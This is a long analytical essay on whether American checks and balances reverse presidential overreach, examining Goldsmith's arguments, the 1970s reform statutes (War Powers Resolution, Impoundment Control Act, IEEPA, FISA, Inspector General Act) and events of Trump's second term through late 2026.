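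Salim Hamdan, once Osama bin Laden's driver, faced trial before a military commission that President Bush had created by order. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the commissions violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Congress responded within four months by authorising new commissions and barring foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from seeking habeas corpus. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court struck down that bar by five votes to four. A judge ordered Lakhdar Boumediene's release that November, and he left for France in May 2009 after more than seven years at the base.

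Leaks gave judges and members of Congress information to act on. In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Washington Post reported on the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, and a month later The New York Times revealed that the government was wiretapping without warrants. The Times had held that story for a year at the administration's request. The Senate voted 90 to 9 in 2005 to ban cruel treatment of prisoners, and most Republicans supported the ban against their president's wishes.

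Goldsmith's essay *Obama*, which sets out the book's argument, describes an investigator inside the CIA who found abuses in its interrogation programme and helped to change these practices long before the public knew. Military and intelligence lawyers also checked operations against thousands of rules, many dating from the 1970s.

Goldsmith used this history to explain why Obama kept most of Bush's counterterrorism policies. By January 2009, he argued, the other branches had "vetted, altered, and blessed" almost the entire programme, so Obama inherited policies with wide legal and political support. Ingber puts more weight on bureaucratic habit. Both explanations are plausible, but Goldsmith's is awkward for the account he defends, because if checks make a power legitimate by correcting it, they can stop the worst acts and still leave the president stronger. Goldsmith says this himself and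 regards it as mostly a good result.

Goldsmith's critics disagreed. *Executive Power in War*, a largely admiring response to the book, pointed out that both candidates in 2008 had wanted to close Guantánamo, yet after the 2012 election the prison was "more durable than ever". A review for the Federalist Society rejected his relative calm about the process and described the pursuit of CIA officers as persecution. Goldsmith himself conceded that the watchers had revealed harmful secrets and slowed necessary decisions.

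### Goldsmith since January 2025

Many of the watchers in Goldsmith's book worked for the executive branch. In a May 2025 essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), he wrote that President Trump's second administration had carried out a "comprehensive elimination of legal and norm-based checks" within that branch. He thought Trump was extending a pattern that both parties had created, in which each president's new step became a precedent for the next.

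The first dismissals show how one president can disable several oversight bodies at once. Those dismissed included 17 inspectors general, the head of the office that protects whistleblowers and the director of the government ethics office, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Drezner's *Sometimes Constitutional Law is Naive*. In February 2025 Trump also removed a member of the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. After another member's term expired, the board could not issue decisions until October, according to Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, an assessment by Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel.

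At a conference in August 2025, Goldsmith admitted that he had not appreciated how many good legal arguments a president had for dismissing officials. He explained that the statutes had many gaps, which custom had covered until then (panel transcript, *Why Courts Can't Save America From This President*, The UnPopulist, 2025). A president who ignores custom can often dismiss an agency's officials without winning any constitutional argument.

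Goldsmith's study of inspectors general in spring 2026 was gloomy but found exceptions. By then Trump had removed about 20 of them, and the Senate had confirmed eight replacements, most with ties to the administration (Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*). Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting inspector general at the Defense Department, still completed a report very critical of Secretary Pete Hegseth, which the Senate Armed Services Committee's leaders from both parties had requested. But Stebbins's confirmed successor froze a proposal to examine the administration's strikes on suspected drug boats. Goldsmith concluded that inspectors general depend heavily on Congress, and blamed the Senate for much of their decline.

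Goldsmith has been less pessimistic about checks outside the executive branch. In their December 2025 assessment, he and Bauer judged that Trump had changed the presidency "not yet as much as it seems to many". When Trump lost the tariff case in February 2026, Goldsmith described him in The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Prof. Jack Goldsmith (Harvard) on the Tariff Decision* (2026) as "seethingly acquiescing" in a ruling he hated. Trump also obeyed whenever he lost in court during his first term, according to *The Age of the Winning Executive*.

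However, obeying a judgment does not undo everything that happened before it. Courts ruled against Trump's executive orders punishing law firms, but some firms had already given in, and Goldsmith and Bauer thought the orders had frightened others. Judges also threw out the indictments of two of his opponents, James Comey and Letitia James, while Persuasion's *Unbalanced Powers* described challenges from Congress as "tepid, at best".

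The best recent evidence for this account is the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump had claimed sweeping authority over how states ran them, but courts blocked virtually all of his efforts to use it, according to the Cato Institute's *It Was Failed Election Meddling, Not Absence of Election Meddling*. Bauer (2026), in *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed*, reports that the vote went smoothly, losing Republicans conceded, and Trump said he would respect his party's heavy defeat. State and local officials run American elections, and a president can't dismiss them. Some were Republicans who resisted openly. Bauer and Goldsmith (2026), in *Republican Pushback on the Administration's Election Program*, report that 38 current and former election officials, several from strongly Republican states, told the Supreme Court that the administration's mail-ballot rule could not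 work in time.

Goldsmith still saw danger after this. Two weeks after the election, he asked in Executive Functions whether Trump's nominee to run the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, could hamper it for fifteen years. In his 2025 essay, he had called for reform by the Court and Congress and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He added that all of these depend on electing a president who, in Schlesinger's phrase, has "checks and balances incorporated within his own breast". This is a considerable retreat from his 2012 argument that outside forces mattered more than a president's own inclinations.

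### Hearings, polls and unilateral action

Goldsmith relies on cases and interviews. Political scientists have used much larger samples to test whether Congress and public opinion restrain presidents.

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2016), counted nearly 13,000 days of investigative hearings in Congress between 1898 and 2014. In the data from 1953 onward, twenty extra days of hearings in a month were associated with a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval rating, after allowing for the economy and other influences. Because committees might choose to investigate presidents who are already unpopular, Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment. An accusation of misconduct did more damage when respondents read that it came from a congressional committee than when it had no such source. Hearings avoid the veto problem, because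 a committee can hold them without the president's signature.

Dino Christenson and Kriner, in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020), asked why presidents don't act alone more often when Congress and the courts seldom overturn what they do. They compared approval ratings with the number of important executive orders issued from the 1950s to Trump's first term, and found that popular presidents issued more. In their survey experiments, criticism from Congress or judges reduced support for a policy the president had imposed alone. But they found that few people objected to unilateral action in itself, and most judged it by whether they liked the policy and the president.

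By contrast, Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found in *No Blank Check* (2022) that respondents were generally sceptical of unilateral powers and thought less of a president who used them. Their evidence came from repeated national surveys under Obama and Trump, and from experiments that varied whether a president achieved a policy through Congress or alone. The disagreement with Christenson and Kriner probably comes partly from the questions each study asked, since people who dislike unilateral power in general may still excuse it when their own president uses it for something they want.

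Later evidence gives these studies mixed support. Nixon's approval in Gallup's polls fell from about 67% in January 1973 to 24% just before he resigned. Trump's rose from 39% in October 2019, soon after the House opened its first impeachment inquiry into him, to 49% shortly before the Senate acquitted him. Trump's case suggests that hearings do less damage to a president's approval when voters' party loyalties are strong, though one case can't overturn an average over many decades.

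Trump's second term also fits poorly with the claim that unpopular presidents hold back. Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?* (2026), which argues that few meaningful constraints remain, counts 26 executive orders on his first day and 143 by his hundredth. Gallup never measured his approval above 47% in 2025. He could not run for another term, and his party controlled Congress, so a low rating may have done him little harm.

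In a 2020 article in the American Political Science Review, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested voters more directly by asking Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. These candidates lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average, but only 3.5% when the candidates' parties and policies resembled those in real elections. The smaller loss is enough to decide a close race, but not to threaten a politician in a safe seat.

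The 2026 midterms fit the more hopeful findings better. Bauer and Goldsmith (2026), in *An Extraordinary Vindication of the Electoral Process*, thought that Trump's political weakness and polls predicting a decisive Democratic win had made the result harder to deny. But the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so we can't tell how many voters were punishing his use of power. Public opinion seems to have limited what Trump could get away with in late 2026, although it did not stop him from acting alone in 2025.

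### Four grades of reversal

Reversal can mean several things, so each case needs separate grades for whether the act stopped, whether victims were compensated, whether officials were punished, and whether the president lost the power involved.

Watergate does well on most of these. The cover-up collapsed and Nixon resigned. His campaign paid $775,000 to settle the Democrats' lawsuit. Several of his closest aides, including former attorney general John Mitchell, went to prison, but Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon within a month of his resignation. Congress passed laws against some of the abuses, but presidents kept control of the Justice Department and could still order another dismissal like Cox's.

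Detention after 2001 fits this claim much less well. Congress banned cruel treatment, and Obama ended the CIA's interrogation programme in January 2009. But Congress confirmed the power to detain in 2011, and 15 men were still at Guantánamo in January 2025. American courts dismissed most lawsuits against officials, although in 2024 a jury ordered a contractor to pay $42 million to three former Abu Ghraib prisoners. Canada paid 10.5 million Canadian dollars to Maher Arar, whom American officials had sent to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. Courts-martial convicted low-ranking soldiers, while the Justice Department closed its investigation of the CIA in 2012 without charging anyone. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a reply to Goldsmith, calls this "high-level impunity" and objects that he defined accountability too thinly.

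Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 and returned them on 2 June, the day the Supreme Court ruled against him, so the owners had few losses to be compensated for. No official was punished, but the Court rejected the president's claim that he could seize private industry without a statute.

The FBI secretly spied on and harassed civil rights, left-wing and other groups from 1956 until 1971, when activists stole files from one of its offices and sent them to reporters. A judge later awarded $264,000 to one target, the Socialist Workers Party. A jury convicted Mark Felt, a former senior FBI official, and a colleague over illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned them. The attorney general also issued guidelines restricting such spying, though his successors could loosen them.

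From 1942 the government confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and it closed nearly all the camps by the end of 1945. In 1971 Congress barred the government from detaining citizens unless a statute authorizes it, and in 1988 it passed a law that paid each survivor $20,000. No official was punished.

| Case | Time until the act stopped | Victims compensated | Officials punished | Power removed |
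| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watergate | About two years | Partly | Aides, but not the president | Partly |
| Detention and interrogation after 2001 | About seven years for CIA interrogation; detention continued in 2025 | A few | Low-ranking soldiers | Cruel treatment only |
| Steel seizure | Eight weeks | Owners regained the mills | No | Yes, unless Congress authorises it |
| FBI political surveillance | Fifteen years | A few | Two, later pardoned | Partly, by guidelines |
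| Japanese American internment | More than three years | Yes, after four decades | No | Largely |

The account is therefore strongest as a claim that flagrant acts eventually stop. That can take eight weeks for a steel company with good lawyers and a public order to challenge, or fifteen years for people who did not know that the FBI was behind their troubles. None of the presidents in these cases went to prison. A future president who expects no penalty beyond having to stop might reasonably decide to try.

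### Abuses that nobody discovered

Researchers can count only the abuses that someone discovered. Suppose checks reversed nine of ten known abuses, a success rate of 90%. If another ten remained secret, the true rate would be 45%. Abuses that a president hides successfully therefore make the checks look more effective than they are, and the known cases can't show how many of these there were.

Defenders can reply that the account covers only flagrant abuses, which are visible by definition. This saves the claim, but discovery is then also true by definition, and the account no longer covers the secret bombing of Cambodia or most of the FBI's abuses.

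A better reply is that secrets tend to come out eventually through memoirs, archives and later investigations. The National Security Agency and its predecessors collected copies of international telegrams from 1945 until 1975, when Senate investigators exposed the programme. Historians can therefore be fairly confident that they know about most large abuses from the 1950s, but less confident about the 2010s. But they then have to count a programme that ran in secret for thirty years as a failure of the checks, even though it was exposed and ended.

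A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations could also help estimate how many abuses stay hidden. If reporters found 20 abuses, inspectors general separately found 15, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. The two lists contain 23 different abuses, so only about two would remain hidden. If just five were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, with half of them undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the two groups search independently, but watchers tip one another off, as Felt did with Woodward. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate of hidden abuses too low.

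## The reform statutes of the 1970s and what became of them

Between 1973 and 1978 Congress tried to prevent a repeat of the Nixon years' abuses by passing laws on war, spending, emergencies, surveillance, inspectors general and special prosecutors. Each law took back some of the power that had made the abuses possible. These laws are the best available test of whether such reversals last, though conditions favored the reforms because presidents rarely face a Congress so united. Two thirds of each house voted to override Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution, and only six members of the House voted against the Impoundment Control Act.

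A law can stay in force for fifty years without changing what presidents do, so the reform statutes should be judged by how presidents acted when they wanted something the law forbade, and whether anyone could stop them.

### War after sixty days

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the fighting, but can take up to 30 more days if needed to bring them out safely. Congress can order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president's signature. Since *Chadha*, presidents of both parties have treated this power as unconstitutional.

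Presidents have sent Congress more than a hundred reports under the War Powers Resolution, so the 48-hour rule has some effect. The 60-day rule has had much less. Presidents usually call their reports "consistent with" the resolution, to avoid conceding that it binds them. Only Ford, in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60-day period, and the operation he was reporting, the rescue of an American ship's crew from Cambodian forces, had already ended. Clinton's air war against Serbia ran past 60 days. Members of Congress sued him, but the courts dismissed the case because the members had no standing.

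In 2011 President Obama avoided the 60-day limit by reading the word "hostilities" narrowly. American aircraft began bombing Libya in March, and the 60 days ran out in May. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because no American troops were on the ground, the Libyans could barely return fire, and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. According to The New York Times, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer both disagreed, but Obama followed other advisers. The drafters had chosen "hostilities" in 1973 because they thought it broader than "armed conflict". Congress did not defend their reading, and on one day in June 2011 the House rejected both a measure to authorise the operation and another to restrict its funding.

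Obama's reading of "hostilities" allows a president to bomb people indefinitely if they cannot fight back. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that its strikes on suspected drug boats were not hostilities either, for much the same reason.

That argument would not work for a war in which Iran was killing American soldiers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, without a vote of Congress. As the 60-day deadline approached, the administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had stopped the count, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. On 1 May Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated", but they resumed on 7 July. Reagan's lawyers had made a similar argument in the 1980s by treating a series of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents. If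 a pause restarts the 60-day count, a president can fight indefinitely by pausing every eight weeks. By mid-November, however, the second round alone had lasted more than four months, so the administration was past the limit even by its own count.

Congress objected more often over Iran than it had over Libya. In June 2025, after an earlier round of strikes on Iran, the Senate rejected a war powers measure by 47 votes to 53. On 23 June 2026 both houses passed a concurrent resolution directing the president to end the war, apparently the first time they had used that procedure. Trump ignored it, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. The House passed further resolutions in July, by 214 to 208, and in September, by 220 to 204. The Senate narrowly rejected the first in September and the second on 19 November, by 48 to 51. *Backing Trump, US Senate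 Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026) counts the November vote as the 21st on war powers since the war began.

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, changed his vote twice. In September he supported ending the war because 60 days had passed since the administration reported that the war had restarted (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). In November he voted no. He said the resolution would not go to the president and so was "just a statement from Congress", which he had already made (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). The 60-day limit can still change a senator's vote, but presidents' refusal to accept concurrent resolutions has persuaded some members that voting for one is pointless.

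The midterm elections will not change this by themselves. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. That is enough to pass a binding joint resolution, but 11 senators and 32 representatives short of overriding a veto. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the effort, said Democrats were considering using the funding bills instead. Congress used that route successfully in 1993, when it barred spending on the American operation in Somalia after March 1994.

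In the resolution's defense, it makes presidents put their legal claims in writing and gives opponents a date on which to force a vote. Presidents also obtained votes in Congress for the largest wars after 1973, against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Afghanistan. They denied needing Congress's approval, so they may have sought it more for political than legal reasons. Trump broke with this practice by waging, without such a vote, a war that had cost more than $47 billion by late October.

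### Emergencies that do not end

In 1973 a Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were still in force. As Becky Little recounts for History.com, one was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, another was Truman's from the Korean War, and Nixon had declared the other two. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. Under the act, any new emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. The act also required each house to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, but for more than forty years neither house met to do so.

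Congress passed a companion law in 1977, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Presidents had been using a First World War statute on trade with enemies to control transactions in peacetime. Congress let them keep many of those powers, such as freezing foreign assets and blocking trade, but required them first to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came largely from abroad.

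Presidents have followed the procedure while keeping many emergencies in force. The Brennan Center for Justice's list, updated to 24 June 2026, contains 91 declarations since 1979. Based on its record of renewals and terminations, about 47 remain in force, only six of which began before 2001. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48. Small differences are unavoidable because some orders extend an older emergency instead of declaring a new one. The Brennan Center lists eleven declarations from Joe Biden's four years and eleven from the first seventeen months of Trump's second term.

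*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024), a report for Congress, found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end one. Yearly renewal has become so routine that when a late notice caused one of the Iran emergencies to technically lapse for two months in early 2018, the next notice simply continued it.

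Most of these emergencies support foreign sanctions, and Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA for that purpose. Some scholars see the law as a quick way for presidents to carry out what Congress wants. The danger is that a president can use a familiar power for a new purpose when the emergency has already been declared and Congress cannot end it without his signature.

In 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and the trade deficit. At one point he raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose one in its almost fifty years.

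In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA gives the president no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives taxation to Congress, and that no other statute granting a power to "regulate" had ever included a power to tax. He noted that when Congress does let presidents impose tariffs, it names them explicitly and usually limits their size or duration, or requires an investigation first.

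The six justices disagreed about how courts should read emergency laws. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language before they conclude that Congress delegated a power of great economic and political importance. They rejected any emergency exception to it and repeated Justice Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The majority that rejected these tariffs therefore did not agree on a general rule that would constrain the next unusual use of an emergency statute.

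Trump complied the same day with an executive order ending the IEEPA tariffs, while another order kept in place his suspension of the duty exemption for small parcels. Within hours he also imposed replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, as Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records. In March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency, although he could no longer use it to impose the tariffs for which he had declared it.

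The ruling still limited Trump's tariff powers, because section 122 is much weaker than the power he had claimed under IEEPA. Section 122 caps the surcharge at 15% and limits it to 150 days, whereas Trump had claimed that IEEPA allowed any rate on any country for any length of time. But the ruling came late, after the government had collected more than $130 billion and other countries had made agreements with Trump under the threat of the tariffs.

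### Money that Congress has appropriated

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 in response to Nixon's impoundments. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and he may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does nothing, he must release it. He may delay spending for a few practical reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks whether he complies, and its head, the comptroller general, can sue if he does not (GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*).

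Congress originally let presidents delay spending for policy reasons too, unless one house objected. *Chadha* made that one-house veto unenforceable, but Reagan kept delaying spending. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the power to delay as well, because Congress would not have granted it without the veto. Congress wrote the result into law that year. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the president kept the power after Congress lost its veto. A court can prevent *Chadha* from expanding presidential power in this way if it strikes down the power together with the check.

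For several decades presidents mostly observed the act, with some exceptions. In 2019 the White House budget office withheld military aid for Ukraine while Trump pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, which contributed to Trump's first impeachment. GAO concluded that withholding the aid broke the law, but by then the administration had released the money.

Trump's second administration has both used the act's procedure and worked around it. In July 2025 Congress approved a package of cancellations Trump had requested, the first time since 1992 that a president had used the act to get such a bill passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). At the end of August he asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, before the 45 days could run out, so if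 he held the money until then it would expire whatever Congress decided. Critics call this a "pocket rescission". GAO, which has considered the tactic since the 1970s, says the act does not permit it because it would let a president "in effect, change the law".

Who could sue mattered more than GAO's opinion. On 13 August 2025, in another dispute over foreign aid, an appeals court ruled two to one that only GAO could sue to enforce the act (Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025)). On 26 September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding $4 billion while the case continued, partly because it thought the government would probably win on the question of who could sue. The money expired four days later, although the Court had not decided whether pocket rescissions were legal. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the money would "now never reach its intended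 recipients" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Trump did it again in September 2026, with about $1 billion. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants* (fedbudgetguy, 2026), a running log of press reports, quotes the Associated Press on the lawsuits that followed. One judge temporarily stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring. The plaintiffs now also rely on the Constitution and the annual spending laws, to avoid depending on the 1974 act.

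GAO has the clearest right to sue but has not used it. Of the ten recent decisions on its website, six found at least a partial violation and four found none, which suggests that it does not simply side against the administration. In October 2026 it also found that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health research. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, told reporters that GAO's acting head was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. GAO may also have a legal reason not to sue. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the comptroller general answers to Congress and so cannot exercise executive power, and the administration would surely argue that enforcing a statute in court is an executive function.

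The president also nominates the comptroller general. That October the White House was considering Eric Ueland, the budget director's deputy, for the job. In that role he would have led the only body with a clear right to sue over the budget office's decisions.

Pocket rescissions are a small part of the problem. The Associated Press calculated that the administration had cut or frozen $177 billion in grants by September 2026. Some of those cuts were probably lawful, and some recipients have recovered money by suing on grounds other than the 1974 act. In one case, a judge found that officials had probably cancelled grants to the American Academy of Pediatrics in retaliation. The act no longer guarantees that the government will spend what Congress appropriates, although it worked as a restraint for about fifty years, longer than most reforms last.

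### Surveillance and the court that approves it

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) followed the Senate's exposure of decades of spying on Americans. It required the government to get a warrant from a new secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get one, the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The act also made it a crime for officials to deliberately ignore the law.

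In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept without warrants some calls and emails between the United States and foreign countries. Most members of Congress did not know about the programme. Bush's lawyers argued that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA, and later that Congress had implicitly approved the programme when it authorised force against al-Qaeda.

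The first serious resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 the Justice Department, on Goldsmith's advice, refused to certify the part of the programme that collected records of internet communications in bulk. Bush renewed it anyway, but suspended it when senior officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. Four months later the FISA court approved a version of the same collection, so the officials had enforced the law but mostly changed the collection's legal basis.

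Something similar happened on a larger scale after The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005. The administration brought it under the FISA court's supervision in January 2007, and Congress amended the law in July 2008. Under what is now section 702, the court approves general rules once a year, and the government can then target foreigners outside the country without individual warrants. The government inevitably also collects many messages that Americans send to those people. Congress also gave the telephone companies that had helped Bush immunity from lawsuits, and nobody was prosecuted for the wiretapping.

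Congress got something in return, including a new requirement that the government obtain a court order before targeting an American abroad. The president can also no longer claim to be acting alone and in secret. But the power grew once Congress had made it lawful. The government reported about 89,000 foreign targets under section 702 in 2013 and about 292,000 in 2024. Whether the checks reversed this programme depends on whether one counts only illegal programmes or counts what the government can read, since by the second measure the programme survived and expanded.

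FISA has still reduced surveillance in some cases. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting the records of most Americans' phone calls, an appeals court ruled that the statute did not permit it, and in 2015 Congress ended the programme. Congress has also put expiry dates on section 702, so presidents have had to keep asking for its renewal. It renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years.

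### Inspectors general and the independent counsel

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put inspectors general in a dozen federal agencies, and Congress later extended it to many more. They can demand documents, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The act let the president dismiss them but required him to give his reasons. Reagan removed all of them on his first day in office and reappointed several after complaints. Congress later required the president to notify it 30 days before a removal, and in 2022 it required "detailed and case-specific reasons".

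In January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect, citing only "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found it obvious that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give Congress the required 30 days' notice and then lawfully dismiss them again. Congress presumably required notice so that senators would have time to object before the offices were empty, but the ruling removed most of the president's incentive to give it.

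*Slaughter* makes it very unlikely that Congress could protect inspectors general more strongly, for example by allowing dismissal only for misconduct. The duty to explain a dismissal may survive, because it doesn't stop the president from dismissing anyone. The rest of the act remains in force, so the offices still investigate and publish reports. The president's choice of appointees now largely determines how critical those reports are.

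Congress passed the independent counsel law, part of the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, in direct response to Nixon's dismissal of Archibald Cox. If the attorney general found that accusations against a senior official deserved further investigation, he had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint a prosecutor from outside the government. Under the law, that prosecutor could not be fired at will.

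The independent counsel law did restrain presidents, and that made it unpopular. Republicans turned against it when Lawrence Walsh spent more than six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Democrats turned against it when Kenneth Starr's inquiry into an old land deal led to Clinton's impeachment over a sexual relationship. Critics in both parties complained that a prosecutor with one target, no deadline and almost no budget limit would keep looking until he found something. By 1999 even Starr told the Senate not to renew the law. Congress had given it an expiry date, and it lapsed that June without a vote.

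Congress abandoned this law, partly for good reasons, although the Supreme Court had upheld it and no president had eroded it. Justice Department regulations replaced it, and they let the attorney general appoint and dismiss a special counsel. Robert Mueller investigated Trump under those rules from 2017. According to Mueller's report, Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed, and McGahn refused. An investigator's protection again depended, as in 1973, on whether officials would obey the president.

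### Which laws still bind

| Law | What Congress wanted | How it lost force | Effect in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | End unauthorised wars after 60 days | Narrow readings of "hostilities"; courts refuse to hear cases | Reports and votes, but no enforced deadline |
| Impoundment Control Act (1974) | Make presidents spend appropriated money | Requests timed for the end of the fiscal year; GAO does not sue | Weak, though recipients sometimes win on other grounds |
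| National Emergencies Act (1976) | End permanent emergencies | Routine renewal; ending one takes a veto-proof majority | Yearly notices, with about 47 emergencies in force |
| IEEPA (1977) | Confine economic powers to unusual foreign threats | Presidents applied it to more targets and purposes | Broad power over sanctions, none over tariffs |
| FISA (1978) | Require court approval for intelligence wiretaps | Secret programme in 2001; Congress authorised much of it in 2008 | Warrants to target people in the United States; looser rules for foreigners abroad |
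| Inspector General Act (1978) | Put independent watchdogs in agencies | Dismissals without notice; no reinstatement | Offices still report, but their heads are easy to dismiss |
| Independent counsel law (1978) | Keep prosecutors safe from the president | Congress let it expire in 1999 | None |

FISA binds most firmly because the executive needs help from outsiders to spy on a large scale. Telephone and internet companies risk lawsuits if they hand over private messages without legal authority, so their lawyers want a court order or a statute. That is why the immunity Congress granted them in 2008 mattered so much. IEEPA's limits bind in the case of tariffs because every importer who pays one loses money and can sue. Lawsuits by five small businesses and twelve states were enough to defeat the president's main economic policy.

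Courts rarely accept that anyone is entitled to sue over an unauthorised war or an emergency that should have ended years ago. The aid groups that lost their funding in 2025 were clearly harmed, but the courts doubted that the 1974 act let them sue. Congress could improve the act considerably by explicitly allowing the intended recipients of withheld money to sue.

Expiry dates also restrain a president, who needs a majority in Congress to keep section 702 or a section 122 tariff in force. They help Congress only when they apply to a presidential power. The independent counsel law was a check on the president, and its expiry date removed that check. One option Casey and colleagues list for Congress is a rule that emergencies end unless both houses approve them, but a president who opposed that change could veto it.

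## Which kinds of overreach the checks catch

Whether the checks catch an overreach depends less on how visible it is than on whether somebody can get a judge to rule on it, and whether that judge shares the president's view of the law. Importers defeated President Trump's emergency tariffs in court, but nobody has found a way to enforce the 60-day limit on an unauthorised war. It is partly true that the checks catch flagrant acts and miss gradual growth in power. That claim would reconcile the two accounts by making Schlesinger right about the long rise in presidential power and his critics right about the scandals.

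### What makes an act catchable

Overreach is easier to challenge when a president acts in public, because no one has to uncover it first. Opponents challenged Trump's order on birthright citizenship within a day. By contrast, the targets of the FBI's secret operations in the 1950s and 1960s often didn't know whom to challenge.

Someone must also have suffered a harm that entitles them to sue. A lawsuit is more likely when the harm falls heavily on a few people, because a million people who lose $5 each usually won't hire a lawyer, as a company that lost $5 million would.

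A clear legal line, such as a date or a flat prohibition, lets people who disagree about policy agree that the president has broken a rule. In a 1997 model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, citizens can restrain a ruler only by acting together, and each will take the risk only if he expects the others to see the same act as a violation. If the limit is vague, a ruler can wrong one group while keeping the support of another.

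Most checks are slow, so they work best when the act can be delayed or undone. In March 2025 the administration flew more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, and did not turn the planes around when a judge ordered it to. A month later the Supreme Court stopped the administration from deporting another group, whose lawyers had appealed to the justices in time.

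Opponents also need a motive strong enough to make a fight worthwhile. The twelve states that sued over the tariffs all had Democratic attorneys general, who could expect their voters to approve.

### Why small lawful steps escape

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" had become a more common danger. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, usually through legal channels such as a vote in parliament, a referendum or a court ruling. Her examples included Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Ecuador under Rafael Correa. She thought this gradual process rarely produces the single shocking event that would unite an opposition.

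The law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg drew a similar distinction in *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy* (2018). Collapse is a rapid end to democracy, as in a military coup. Erosion is gradual damage to competitive elections, free speech and association, and the rule of law. They thought collapse was unlikely in the United States and erosion was a much more serious danger, partly because the Constitution protects less well against erosion.

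Their explanation is that a leader can often defend each step on its own. Other democracies may have the same rule, or an earlier government may have done something similar. A court decides the case in front of it, so it asks whether that step broke a law and doesn't usually consider the combined effect of that step and the others. Each step can also weaken whoever might have objected to the next.

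In 2011, for example, Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. The European Union's highest court ruled against Hungary in 2012, but on grounds of age discrimination. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges did not get their old positions back.

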